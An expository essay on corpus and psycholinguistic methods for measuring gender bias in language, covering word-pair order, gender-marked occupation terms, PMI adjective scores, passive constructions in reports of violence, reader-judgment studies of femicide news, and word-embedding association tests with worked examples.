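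The usual measure is the share of pairs in which the male word comes first. Feminists see male-first pairs as a sign of rank, and Thomas Wilson's 16th-century advice to put the man first supports them. But people also have habits about the order of pairs that have nothing to do with gender, as in "salt and pepper". Corpus linguists such as Sandra Mollin and Heiko Motschenbacher have examined several rival explanations:

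- Length. Speakers tend to put the shorter word first.
- Rhythm. Speakers prefer stressed and unstressed syllables to alternate, as they do in "men and women" but not in "women and men".
- Sound. Certain vowels tend to come first, as in "tick-tock".
- Frequency. The more common word comes to mind sooner, so speakers say it first.

Length gives these predictions for some familiar pairs.

| Usual order | Syllables | Order that length predicts |
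|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1 and 2 | Men first |
| Sons and daughters | 1 and 2 | Sons first |
| Boys and girls | 1 and 1 | No prediction |
| Husband and wife | 2 and 1 | Wife first |
| Ladies and gentlemen | 2 and 3 | Ladies first |
| Bride and groom | 1 and 1 | No prediction |

"Men and women" is weak evidence of androcentrism, since length and rhythm would put the men first anyway. "Husband and wife" is much stronger evidence, because length and rhythm both favor "wife and husband", which puts the shorter word first and alternates stressed and unstressed syllables perfectly. "Wife" is also usually the more common word in English, which favors putting it first too. Yet this was the pair in which The Guardian most often put the man first. Vowel sounds explain little about the order of any of these pairs, because the vowels in "boys" and "girls", for instance, don't contrast the way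 those in "tick" and "tock" do.

"Bride and groom" contradicts any theory that men always come first. The bride may come first because people tend to treat her as the centre of a wedding, and the more central person is named first. If so, word order reflects ideas about gender that depend on the setting. Mollin's research on English word pairs of all kinds found that meaning predicts their order better than length or rhythm does.

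A researcher could allow for the rival explanations by estimating how often the male word would come first given its length, rhythm and frequency, and then measuring how far the corpus departs from that estimate. Length and rhythm are safe to include because there is no reason to think that sexism made "women" a longer word than "men". Including frequency is riskier, because if writers mention men more often as a result of treating them as the standard case, adjusting for frequency will remove part of the bias that the researcher wants to measure.

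Fixed phrases should also be analyzed separately. Most people who write "husband and wife" are repeating a centuries-old phrase, so its word order reflects the history of English more than their own choice. Pairs without a settled order, such as the names of a particular couple, are better evidence of which order today's writers choose.

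## Measuring gender-marked terms and the words used to describe women

Marked terms such as "female lawyer" show whose gender writers thought worth stating. To measure marking, a researcher has to find the marked terms and then work out how often writers could have used one but didn't. The second step is harder, and raw counts leave it out.

### Finding the marked terms

A parser can find phrases like "female lawyer" without also returning "the lawyer for the female defendant", as a plain search for "female" near "lawyer" would. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, parsed 119 billion words of Reddit and 3 billion words of Wikipedia and collected every case in which an adjective such as "female" or "male" modified one of 37 occupations. But parsers usually treat "woman" in "woman writer" as a noun, so a search for adjectives will probably miss most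 phrases of that kind.

Searching a corpus for "woman" before any noun would find gender-marked terms, but the same search for "man" does not show how often writers mark men. Riikonen (2026), in *A Man Grabbed a Female and Robbed her of a Purse*, tried both searches in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains about a billion words. "Woman" came before another noun over 20,000 times, often in phrases such as "woman writer" and "woman voter", and "man" did so nearly 18,000 times. But the most common result for "man" was "man man", apparently from transcripts that repeat every word, and nearly all the others were compounds such as "man cave", which refers to a room rather than a person.

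A researcher can find "career woman" with a short list of terms, but it has no plain form because English has no ordinary word for a person with a career. The researcher can instead compare it with "career man", or with "family man", which implies the opposite assumption about men.

After removing words like "business" and "witness", the researcher still has to decide which nouns ending in "-ess" to count. Holmes's *Inferring language change from computer corpora* compared British texts from 1961 with New Zealand texts from 1986 and counted only the forms that writers could have avoided. "Authoress" in a newspaper counts because the writer could have used "author", but "the Duchess of York" and "governess" in a biography don't. "Heroine" is harder to classify, since one of the New Zealand writers called a woman a "hero".

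The choice of which uses to count can change a result considerably. In the New Zealand corpus, "Ms" made up 4.1% of the 390 uses of "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms". Holmes then removed cases in which "Ms" was not a real option, such as "Miss Universe" and a horse called Hasty Miss, and kept only press texts, because novelists choose titles to suit their characters. These exclusions raised the share of "Ms" to 14.7% (14 of 95).

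The word "girl" doesn't show the person's age, so somebody has to read the passage to tell whether it means a child or an adult. In 2002, Robert Sigley and Janet Holmes studied five corpora of a million words each and found that "girl" is three times as likely as "boy" to refer to an adult. The comparison with "boy" matters because people also call grown men "the boys". MacArthur, Cundiff and Mehl, in *Estimating the Prevalence of Gender-Biased Language in Undergraduates’ Everyday Speech*, looked for the same usage in recordings of 175 American students, and treated "girl" for a woman as infantilizing. That label is easier to defend for a woman of 40 than for a student of 18, whose friends may all call themselves girls.

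### Surgeons and nurses

Suppose a corpus refers to 900 male and 100 female surgeons, and to 50 male and 950 female nurses. For each gender in a role, the marking rate is the share of references that are marked.

| | References | Marked references | Marking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Female surgeons | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Male nurses | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Female nurses | 950 | 19 | 2% |

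Raw counts understate how unevenly writers mark gender in both roles. "Female surgeon" is about three times as common as "male surgeon", but writers are 30 times as likely to mark a surgeon's gender when the surgeon is a woman. "Female nurse" and "male nurse" are almost equally common, but writers are 20 times as likely to mark a nurse's gender when the nurse is a man. Combining women and men would hide both differences, because writers mark gender in 39 of the 1,000 references to each role.

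If a male norm were the only cause of marking, writers would have no reason to mark male nurses so often. Writers therefore also mark gender when it is rare in a role, and the 30% for female surgeons could come from either cause or both. Researchers can separate the two causes by looking at roles with equal numbers of women and men. If the corpus also refers to 500 male and 500 female journalists, and writers mark 1% of the men and 4% of the women, rarity can't explain the gap.

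Researchers can't reliably use the surgeons and nurses to estimate marking rates in a role with equal numbers of women and men, because their choice of curve would decide which gender seemed to be the exception. If the marking rate falls in a straight line as a gender's share of the role grows, the estimate is 17% for women and 19% for men. If the rate falls by a constant proportion for each extra percentage point of share, the estimate is 8% for women and 6% for men.

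Ju and colleagues tested whether writers mention gender most when it is unusual for the job. They based the idea on an experiment in which people almost always mentioned the colour of a blue banana and never that of a yellow one. They used American labour statistics to score each occupation's gender imbalance, from 0 for equal numbers to 1 for a single gender. The scores had almost no correlation with how writers mention gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia).

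On Reddit, writers instead used both "female" and "male" more often for occupations where women are the majority, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.42. Ju and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to think of women than men as having a gender, so a job associated with women brings gender to mind. This would still be androcentrism, but unlike the complaint about "lady doctor", it predicts that "female nurse" will be common too.

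The evidence against rarity is weaker than the correlation of 0.13 suggests. With only 37 occupations, that correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.44. The team also couldn't count mentions of female and male nurses directly, because a plain "nurse" doesn't reveal the person's gender. They used labour statistics instead, which assumes that people on Reddit discuss female and male nurses in proportion to their numbers in the workforce.

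Women's share of an occupation in texts can differ greatly from their share in the workforce. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 school books from 34 countries, found that 18 of the 20 most common occupations, including "teacher", appeared more often with male words than with female ones. The exceptions were "nurse" and "domestic help". In the surgeon example, suppose women are 25% of real surgeons but 10% of those in the corpus. A researcher who relied on the labour statistics would divide the 30 uses of "female surgeon" by 250 instead of 100, and get a marking rate of 12% instead of 30%.

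Even an accurate marking rate doesn't show why writers mark a role for gender. Articles about inequality can raise the rate, as Leavy and colleagues suspected had happened in The Guardian.

### Scoring the words that describe people

Marking is one way to describe a woman, and the other adjectives that writers attach to her raise a similar problem of comparison. Most corpora mention men more often, so a word may describe more men than women just because there are more men to describe. Researchers correct for this with an association score, which compares how often a word describes women with how often it would by chance. A common one is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

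PMI(*word*, women) = log₂ (observed uses for women / expected uses for women)

The expected number of times a word describes women is the word's total uses multiplied by women's share of all the adjectives describing people. If a corpus has 40,000 such adjectives and 10,000 of them describe women, a quarter of each word's uses would describe women if gender made no difference.

| Adjective | All uses | Uses for women | Expected for women | PMI |
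|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 200 | 150 | 50 | 1.58 |
| Ambitious | 200 | 20 | 50 | −1.32 |
| Pregnant | 100 | 100 | 25 | 2.00 |
| Sprightly | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

A score of 0 means the word describes women as often as expected by chance, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected uses. "Beautiful" describes women three times as often as expected, while "ambitious" describes them less than half as often as expected.

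"Pregnant" and "sprightly" have the same pointwise mutual information (PMI) score, and both rank above "beautiful". "Pregnant" scores high because women bear children, which is not evidence of prejudice. The score for "sprightly" is based on a single use. PMI often ranks rare words at the top in this way, so researchers usually set a minimum number of uses or shrink scores that are based on little evidence.

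### Two decades of word lists

In 2008 Michael Pearce examined the words that occur with "man" and "woman" in the British National Corpus, 100 million words of late 20th-century English. Women tended to be the object of verbs of sexual violence, coercion and observation, such as "rape", "regulate" and "monitor". They were the subject of verbs that made them sound irritating, such as "nag", "fuss" and "cluck". Men were both subject and object of verbs of non-sexual violence. They were also the subject of "bewitch", "captivate" and "charm", which stereotypes might have led a researcher to expect with women.

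In a 2010 study of adjectives in British newspapers, Carmen Rosa Caldas-Coulthard and Rosamund Moon found that the favourable ones for women were often about appearance. Newspapers comment on men's bodies too, as "hunky" in the paper's title, "Curvy, hunky, kinky", suggests, so the claim has to be about how often they do this for each sex.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) tested that claim on 3.5 million digitised books. It used 23 word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", and about 37 million cases in which an adjective described one of these words. Its model extends PMI by shrinking scores that have little evidence behind them and by sorting adjectives into positive, negative and neutral, largely using a dictionary.

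The positive adjectives most associated with women included "beautiful", "lovely" and "chaste", while those for men included "just", "brave" and "rational". Among the 200 highest-scoring adjectives for each gender and sentiment, those for women were significantly more often about bodies and emotions. Verbs for women were also more often about bodies. The team found almost no difference in sentiment, except that adjectives for men were more often neutral. Neither gender had significantly more positive or negative adjectives. Measuring only how favourably the books describe women would therefore have missed the greater focus on their bodies and emotions.

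Some odd entries on the lists are easier to understand in light of the books. "Maternal" is on the men's list, probably because of phrases such as "maternal uncle", and "Merovingian" is there because the word pairs include "king". "Righteous", "rational" and "sinless" may come partly from sermons and philosophy in which "man" means humanity. If so, the generic masculine partly explains why these virtues are on the men's list.

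Hoyle and colleagues also compared their scores with older surveys in which people had judged which adjectives were typical of women or men. The correlation was 0.59 for one set of 63 adjectives and 0.33 for another of 300. One source of disagreement was "effeminate", which people judge highly feminine but which the books apply only to men. The two methods can disagree because surveys measure what people associate with a word rather than whom writers use it to describe. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) takes the survey approach, with 14,706 ratings of more than 300 physical attributes, some of them from novels.

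Recent corpus studies still use similar lists and still have trouble separating a writer's attitude from the topic. *Men as offenders while women as victims* (2025) looked at the verbs and adjectives used with "man" and "woman" in English United Nations documents. Men were often offenders and women victims, which resembles part of Pearce's result. But the UN writes about violence against women to help reduce it, and the study gives that agenda as one likely cause.

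Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the adjectives, verbs and nouns most strongly associated with the people in 1.8 million articles from the German newspaper taz. A high score can reflect who is in the news as well as how journalists describe them. If "jung" ("young") scored high for women, for example, this could mean that journalists mention youth more readily when writing about women, or that the women in the news are younger than the men. Comparing women and men of the same age would help distinguish between these explanations.

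### Reading the lines behind the list

A list of adjectives doesn't show who used them. If a jealous rival in a novel calls the heroine "shrewish", the program adds one to the count for women, just as it would if the narrator had said it. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored both the speaker and the genre.

The speaker matters most for reclaimed words, which are insults that members of the insulted group now use about themselves with pride or affection. Sha, Vallery and McEnery (2026), in *Gendered representations in swearing*, studied "bitch" and "bastard" in recorded British conversations in which they knew the speaker's sex and could identify the target's. Speakers mostly used "bastard" about men, usually for unfair or dishonest behaviour. Women often used "bitch" to criticise how other women treated people or handled their emotions, but the word could also express assertive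 femininity. Counting every "bitch" as an insult to women would therefore mix the two uses. Most written corpora don't record the speaker's sex, so a researcher would have to infer it from the text.

Reading a random sample of the matching lines can recover some of this. Riikonen started from a common complaint on social media that people call women "females" but men "men". The raw counts seemed to refute it, because "male" appeared as a noun near "woman" more often than "female" did near "man". Riikonen then read 100 lines of each kind and discarded 19 "female" lines and 28 "male" lines. Some used the word as an adjective, and a few came from television transcripts that labeled a speaker "unidentified female" or "unidentified male".

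Riikonen judged the noun inappropriate in 53 of the 81 remaining "female" lines (65%) and 39 of the 72 "male" ones (54%). Chance could easily produce that gap in such small samples. The reasons differed more clearly, with 45% of the inappropriate "female" lines being sexual, romantic or objectifying, compared with 23% of the "male" ones. Of the inappropriate lines, 42% of those with "female" and 51% of those with "male" drew attention to sexism. One magazine writer, for example, wanted men to improve their "perception of females".

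One reader made these judgments, and other readers might judge differently. Larger projects in which people label sexist sentences by hand have the same problem. But the complaint was partly about how people use "female", and the judgments provide evidence of that, while the raw counts measure only how often people use the word.

The same method would help with "ambitious". Hoyle and colleagues' model puts it among the positive adjectives for men, and a dictionary would rate it as positive for a woman too, even in a sentence like "She was too ambitious for her colleagues' liking". Suppose a researcher reads 100 random lines in which "ambitious" describes a woman and 100 in which it describes a man, and finds that it is a reproach in 40 of the lines about women and 15 of those about men. The 95% confidence intervals are about 31% to 50% and 9% to 23%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.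 PMI would not show this difference because it counts praise and reproach alike. The researcher should hide names and pronouns where possible, since a reader who expects women to be criticised for ambition may mistakenly read a line as critical.

Even a careful reading of lines containing "ambitious" can't show how often writers call a man ambitious and a woman pushy for doing the same thing. *Investigating gendered language through collocation* asks whether people who used "sarcastic" and "patronising" would have labelled the same behaviour differently in a speaker of the other gender. A researcher could start from the behaviour instead of the word, for instance by collecting passages in which somebody asks for a promotion and recording which adjectives follow.

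## Counting subjects, objects and passive sentences

Adjectives show how writers describe women, but the complaint about "He took her by the arm and led her to the car" concerns who does what to whom. "Passive" has several meanings, so a researcher has to decide whether to count verb forms or roles. Parsers find verb forms, which researchers use as clues to the roles.

### How a parser finds who did what

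A parser splits a text into words and labels each one with its part of speech. It then links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "Her husband killed her", it links "husband" to "killed" as the subject and the final "her" to "killed" as the object. With this verb, the subject is the agent and the object is the patient.

In "She was killed by her husband", a form of "be" comes before a past participle, so the parser marks the verb as passive and "she" as a passive subject. The program then looks for a phrase with "by" that names the agent. It can mistake a place or time for the agent, because "by" also introduces these, as in "She was killed by the river". If it finds no agent, as in "She was killed", it records an agentless passive. Some descriptions of states, such as "She was exhausted", also look like agentless passives.

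A search for verbs of killing misses "The murder shocked the town", where the killing is expressed by a noun. A researcher can list nouns such as "murder" and "attack", or use software that assigns words to semantic frames. A frame describes a type of event and its usual participants, such as a killer and a victim in the frame for killing, which covers "murder" as a verb and as a noun. Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dead or Murdered?*, combined this software with a parser to sort sentences about murdered women in Italian newspapers. Their system classes "he murdered her" as an active killing, "she died" as a death expressed with a verb that takes no object, and "the tragedy" as a catastrophe expressed without a verb.

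| Sentence | Label for the woman | Label for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband killed her | Object | Subject |
| She was killed by her husband | Passive subject | Agent after "by" |
| She was killed | Passive subject | None |
| She died | Subject | None |
| The murder shocked the town | None | None |

A program can count patients by adding the objects of active verbs to the subjects of passive ones, and agents by adding the subjects of active verbs to the agents after "by". These rules go wrong when the subject of an active verb doesn't act, as in "She died", "She heard a noise" or "She received a letter". Linguists call a person who perceives or feels something an experiencer, and a person who is given something a recipient. Separating these roles from agents requires information about each verb, or people who label the roles by hand.

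### Women and men in linguists' example sentences

Linguists invent sentences to illustrate points of grammar, such as "John ate the meal and Mary cleaned the dishes". These sentences are useful for studying roles because the writer chooses who does what. A linguist explaining direct objects can write that a man robbed a woman or that a woman robbed a man, while a newspaper has to report what happened.

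*Don't touch my projectile* (Macaulay and Brice, 1997) found that virtually all the syntax textbooks it studied favoured males as subjects and agents. *Gender biases in constructed example sentences* (Kotek, Cépeda and colleagues, 2021) reports that Macaulay and Brice labelled 1,032 examples from one textbook and 200 from each of ten others. The books dated from 1969 to 1994, and their examples included "She's fond of John naked". A 2018 study of six newer textbooks found almost no explicitly sexist examples, but women were only 34% of the people whose gender was clear, and men were still more likely to be subjects and agents.

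The largest study, *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences* (Kotek, Dockum and colleagues, 2021), covers three linguistics journals from 1997 to 2018. Software extracted 30,591 examples from 1,126 articles. 24 students then labelled the gender and role of each person by hand, so the study doesn't test whether a parser could have identified the roles.

Of the 17,676 people whose gender was clear, 32% were women. The students labelled 83% of the men and 78% of the women as subjects. Women were 30% of agents, 35% of patients and 43% of recipients. These last three percentages are hard to interpret because there were so few women in every role. Dividing the same counts by the total for each gender gives a clearer comparison.

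| Role | Share of women's roles | Share of men's roles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 51% | 55% |
| Experiencer | 21% | 22% |
| Patient | 21% | 19% |
| Recipient | 6% | 4% |

Women are agents in about half of their roles, nearly as often as men, so Kotek and colleagues' conclusion that women "lack independent agency" is too strong. The differences are statistically significant, but in a sample this large even small differences usually are.

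Men outnumber women as agents by 6,336 to 2,754, mostly because linguists put fewer women in their examples. If women had been agents at the same rate as men, there would have been about 2,966 female agents, which would have closed only 6% of the gap.

The gap between men and women also varies by topic, which the average doesn't show. In examples about violence, 72% of the men and 69% of the women are subjects. In romantic or sexual examples, the figures are 76% and 59%, so a woman is much more likely than a man to be the one somebody loves, kisses or leaves. A researcher looking for women being acted on would do better to search these examples than the whole collection.

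Over the two decades, the percentage of people in the examples who were women rose slightly, from the low 30s to the mid 30s. The increase came from grammatical objects, while women's share of subjects stayed about the same. Counting only how often women appeared would have made this look like progress, although linguists had mostly added women as the objects of other people's actions.

For examples in other languages, the students relied mainly on the English translations, which can swap subject and object. The French for "I miss you" is "tu me manques", in which the person being missed is the subject. Kotek and colleagues think such cases are rare and point out that their findings were similar for English and other languages. But they compare women's overall share (33% and 31%), which could be similar even if the students had mislabelled many subjects and objects.

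### Why reports of violence use the passive

Critics of news reporting worry that "a woman was raped" takes attention away from the rapist. Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, classified 1,501 verbs from news stories as active or passive. Bohner (2001), in *Writing about rape*, gives their figures for individual verbs. Newspapers used "raped" in the passive 70% of the time, compared with 76% for "murdered", 56% for "robbed", 40% for "touched" and 27% for "thanked" and "forgave".

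The figure for murder is a problem for the theory that journalists use the passive to protect rapists in particular. Henley and colleagues found in a follow-up that the negative meaning of the verbs could explain the pattern. Journalists also have practical reasons to use the passive. When a newspaper first reports a crime, the police may not know who did it, or the law may prevent the newspaper from naming a suspect. Murder victims also can't tell a reporter what the attacker did, as robbery victims often can.

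Comparing male and female perpetrators of the same crime avoids some of these problems. *Double standards in sentence structure* did this for domestic violence, using news stories and accounts that people wrote for the study. Writers used the passive more when the perpetrator was a man. The accounts written for the study are especially useful because newspapers may cover different kinds of cases when the perpetrator is a woman.

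Bohner also showed 67 German students one of two silent film clips of a rape and asked them to describe it. In one clip, strangers attack a woman walking home. In the other, from *The Accused*, the victim has been dancing and apparently flirting with the rapist in a bar. The students used the passive more for the rape than for the other actions in the clip, although they had seen who committed it.

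Among students who saw the bar scene, those who used the passive more also tended to hold the victim more responsible and to accept more rape myths, which are beliefs that excuse rapists and blame victims. This is some evidence that the passive can reveal an attitude, but the correlation comes from about half of a small sample, and the two clips differ in many ways besides the flirting. A passive in a single news report is therefore weak evidence of what its writer thinks.

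### Whether the wording changes what readers think

Henley and colleagues also gave 54 college students invented news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder, and asked them to rate the harm to the victim and the perpetrator's responsibility. Men rated both the harm and the responsibility higher when reports of violence against women were in the active voice than when they were in the passive. Women's ratings did not change in this way. On separate questionnaires, both women and men were more accepting of sexual violence after reading passive reports.

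The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on women. It is therefore weaker evidence that the wording influences only men than that it can influence some readers.

In a larger experiment in 2016, the psychologists Laura Niemi and Liane Young changed who was the subject of most sentences. They gave 343 people online four descriptions of sexual assaults. For half of the readers, the victim was the subject of about three-quarters of the sentences, and for the other half, the perpetrator was. The readers then divided 100% of the blame among the victim, the perpetrator and the circumstances.

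Readers of the versions about the perpetrator gave the victim about three percentage points less of the blame, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.1. They also rated the victim's responsibility 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale and the perpetrator's use of force 0.7 points higher. The wording did not significantly change how much they blamed the perpetrator.

Readers' moral values, politics, gender and religiosity together explained 8% of the variation in victim blame, and the wording explained another 2%. Readers who cared most about loyalty, authority and purity blamed victims more. The victims were women in three of the descriptions and a man in the fourth, so the result is about victims in general.

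The two versions differ in more than their grammatical subjects. In one description, a modelling agent called Dan persuades a sales clerk called Lisa to come to his studio. The version about Dan says "Dan takes her to his studio", while the version about Lisa says "Lisa accompanies him", which makes her sound more willing. The version about Lisa later leaves Dan out with "She is continually asked", and it ends with Lisa, not Dan, as the subject of "ends up engaging in sexual relations". The readers may have responded to any of these differences.

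The version about Lisa makes her the agent of more actions, and readers of such versions blamed the victim more, which is a problem for anyone who counts female agents as a sign of fair treatment. *Survivors as Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem for news reports. These typically support survivors by granting them agency, but theories of morality suggest that this could have drawbacks. A measure of agency may need to treat "she escaped" and "she went to his flat" differently, even though the woman is the agent in both.

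In *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court*, Langen (2022) used the finding about subjects to build a corpus measure. She counted how often the victim was the grammatical subject in opinions from 51 American appeal courts between 2015 and 2020, and treated a higher frequency as a sign of victim-blaming. Langen compared sexual offences with other crimes against people and found no clear change due to #MeToo, though the movement may have slightly sped up changes already under way.

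The measure extrapolates well beyond the experiment it relies on. Niemi and Young kept the events roughly the same and changed the wording, but court cases differ in their events as well. A victim is also the subject of "testified" in "she testified that he hit her", so a judge who quotes her evidence at length could appear to blame her more on this measure.

No direct replication of the 1995 experiment seems to exist, but researchers have repeated two related ones. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated a study of accidents. The original study found that readers assign more blame and higher costs when a description makes someone the agent, as in "she broke the vase" rather than "the vase broke". Tonković and colleagues confirmed this in English. In Croatian, one experiment found a smaller effect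 on blame and none on the penalty, and a second found no effect on the fine.

The other replication tested an earlier finding that readers attributed more harmful intent to a criminal when the verb presented the action as in progress ("was punching" rather than "punched"). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Effort Finds No Evidence That Grammatical Aspect Affects Perceived Intent*, 12 independent attempts found no such effect, which surprised all 12 teams. It is reasonable to expect that the passive has a small effect on blame, and that this effect differs between languages.

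### Putting the victim first and leaving the perpetrator out

"She was killed by her husband" and "She was killed" both put the woman first, but only the second leaves out her husband. Comparing these two sentences tests the effect of leaving him out, while comparing "Her husband killed her" with "She was killed by her husband" tests the effect of order. An experiment that compares "Her husband killed her" with "She was killed" changes both order and omission at once, so it can't show which change had an effect.

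The same confusion can spoil a corpus count. Suppose two newspapers each report 100 killings of women and use the passive for 60 of them. One mentions the killer in 50 of those 60 sentences and the other in only 10. Their passive counts would be equal, though the second newspaper omits the killer far more often. A researcher should therefore record separately whether the victim is the subject and whether the sentence mentions the perpetrator. Checking nearby sentences also helps, because they can make clear who is suspected, as in "Police arrested her husband on Monday. She was killed at home."

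### Asking readers instead of counting passives

Minnema and colleagues asked readers how the wording of news reports presents responsibility. They took sentences from 2,734 Italian news articles about femicide, the killing of women because of their gender, and used their software to sample different kinds of wording in equal numbers. Their final data cover 400 sentences and 240 readers, mostly university students, with an average age of 23. Each reader judged 50 sentences on one of three questions: where the sentence puts the focus, what it presents as the cause of the death, or on whom it places the blame. They gave scores from 0 to 5 for the murderer, the victim, an object and so on.

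These are the average scores for focus.

| Wording | Focus on the murderer | Focus on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Active verb of killing ("he killed her") | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Passive verb of killing ("she was killed") | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Noun for killing ("the murder") | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Verb of dying ("she died") | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Noun for an event ("the event") | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The biggest contrast is between the active and all the other forms. An earlier analysis of Italian news ranked these forms by how much responsibility they give the killer, with the active first, then the passive, then nouns. Yet passives put no more focus on the murderer than "the murder" did, though they put more on the victim. A researcher who counted only passives would conclude that a newspaper had improved if it switched from "she was killed" to "she died", even though the focus on the murderer would be about the same.

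Minnema and colleagues give one score for all passives of killing, so their table doesn't show how much of the drop from 3.9 to 1.9 comes from sentences that leave the murderer out. Their sentences are real, which makes them more realistic than invented pairs, but they also differ in length, detail and the facts of the case, so grammar may not be the only cause of the differences in score.

The readers were also judging the sentences rather than the crimes. A reader may think that "a tragic incident occurred" assigns no blame and still be certain that the murderer is to blame. The scores are therefore good evidence of how readers think a sentence presents responsibility, but weaker evidence that the sentence changes their own opinion of who is responsible, which is the effect Niemi and Young tested.

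The team then trained models to predict the scores of new sentences, which could extend the measure to a whole newspaper archive. The best model, based on a small Italian language model called BERTino, explained 61% of the variation in scores for blame on the murderer and 65% for focus on him. It explained only 24% for blame on the victim, the subject of most of the feminist criticism. One reason may be that the readers saw little blame on the victim, giving it an average score of 0.5 out of 5.

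Adding grammar to word counts improved the predictions only slightly. Averaged over all the scores, a model that counted words explained 20% of the variation, as did one that counted frames and roles. A model that used both explained 23%. Words such as "ex", "wife" and "kills" were among the best signs that a sentence blamed the murderer. The models were trained on only about 300 sentences, which may have contained too few examples of each construction for the models to make good use of it.

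A measure based on readers' judgements is still better grounded than a count of passives, because someone has checked that the wording affects readers. But the check applies only to similar readers and texts. On average, men in the survey scored the sentences 2.8 for blaming the murderer and women scored them 2.1, so a panel with a different mix of men and women could produce different scores. Minnema and colleagues limit their conclusions to young Italian adults at university, and recommend using the models only for texts about violence against women. Scoring English reports of burglaries, or Italian reports from the 1950s, would require new judgements.

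Neither counting nor modelling shows whether a reporter left the killer out or didn't yet know who he was. One way round this is to analyse only articles published after an arrest. The problem also affects attempts to rewrite the sentences. Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, asked GPT-3 and another language model to rewrite sentences so that they put more responsibility on the perpetrator. One original sentence mentioned only "two deaths", and GPT-3 rewrote it to say that a man had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner. In fact, he had killed his ex-partner and then himself.

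## Measuring associations with word embeddings

Counts of adjectives and grammatical roles include a word only when a writer attaches it directly to a woman or a man. Writers express many stereotypes less directly. A newspaper can link nursing with women for decades and rarely print "female nurse", because its readers already expect a nurse to be a woman. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", so counting these phrases would suggest that nursing is a man's job. In a word embedding, though, "nurse" is closer to the words for women. "Nurse" can be close to "she" because the two words often appear near the same other words, even if they seldom appear together.

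This makes embeddings useful for finding associations that writers never state explicitly. But they give the researcher only a number, with no sentence to read.

### From angles to a score

If an embedding had only two numbers per word, each word could be drawn as an arrow on paper. Leavy and colleagues used cosine similarity on the novels and The Guardian, which is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. It ranges from 1 for arrows that point the same way to −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. Embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but the arithmetic is the same.

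Suppose that in an invented embedding "he" is (0.96, 0.28), "she" is (0.28, 0.96), and "office" is (0.8, 0.6). Each vector has a length of 1, so the cosine between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For "office" and "he", it is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936.

| Word | Numbers | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | (1, 0) | 0.960 | 0.280 | 0.680 |
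| Office | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 | 0.800 | 0.136 |
| Home | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.800 | 0.936 | −0.136 |
| Wedding | (0, 1) | 0.280 | 0.960 | −0.680 |

Another way to get the last column is projection. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (0.68, −0.68), an arrow that runs from "she" towards "he". Multiplying the numbers for "office" by the numbers for this arrow and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.136 again. Positive scores are masculine and negative ones feminine. (Some researchers also divide by the length of the "he minus she" arrow, which changes the scale but not the order of the words.)

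Scores for single words are noisy, so Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared whole sets of words. Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Here *X* could be "salary" and "office", *Y* "home" and "wedding", *A* "he" and *B* "she". Each target word *w* gets a score:

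*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

The effect size is then:

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across *X* and *Y* together

In the example, the averages are 0.408 and −0.408 and the standard deviation is 0.490, so *d* is about 1.7. The maximum is 2.

The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are, so a value of 1.7 does not necessarily mean a large bias. Scores of 0.168, 0.114, 0.086 and 0.032 would also give about 1.7, even though all four words would be closer to "he" and the gap between the sets would be a tenth as wide. Bailey and colleagues therefore needed a different test to find out whether "person" is closer to "man" than to "woman".

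To judge whether chance could explain a result, the researcher regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Four words can be split into the two sets in only six ways. The real grouping gives the largest difference of the six, but a random grouping would match it one time in six, so even an effect size of 1.7 is not significant here. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 groupings. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test also systematically overestimates bias.

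### Occupations, names and a century of adjectives

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the line between "she" and "he" in a public embedding of Google News articles. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest toward "he". The ranking agreed moderately well with American crowd workers' ratings of gender stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.51).

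"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" searched for pairs of words whose embeddings differ in the same direction as those of "she" and "he". The search returned "queen" and "king", but also "nurse" and "surgeon". Ten people judged each of 150 pairs, and at least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them.

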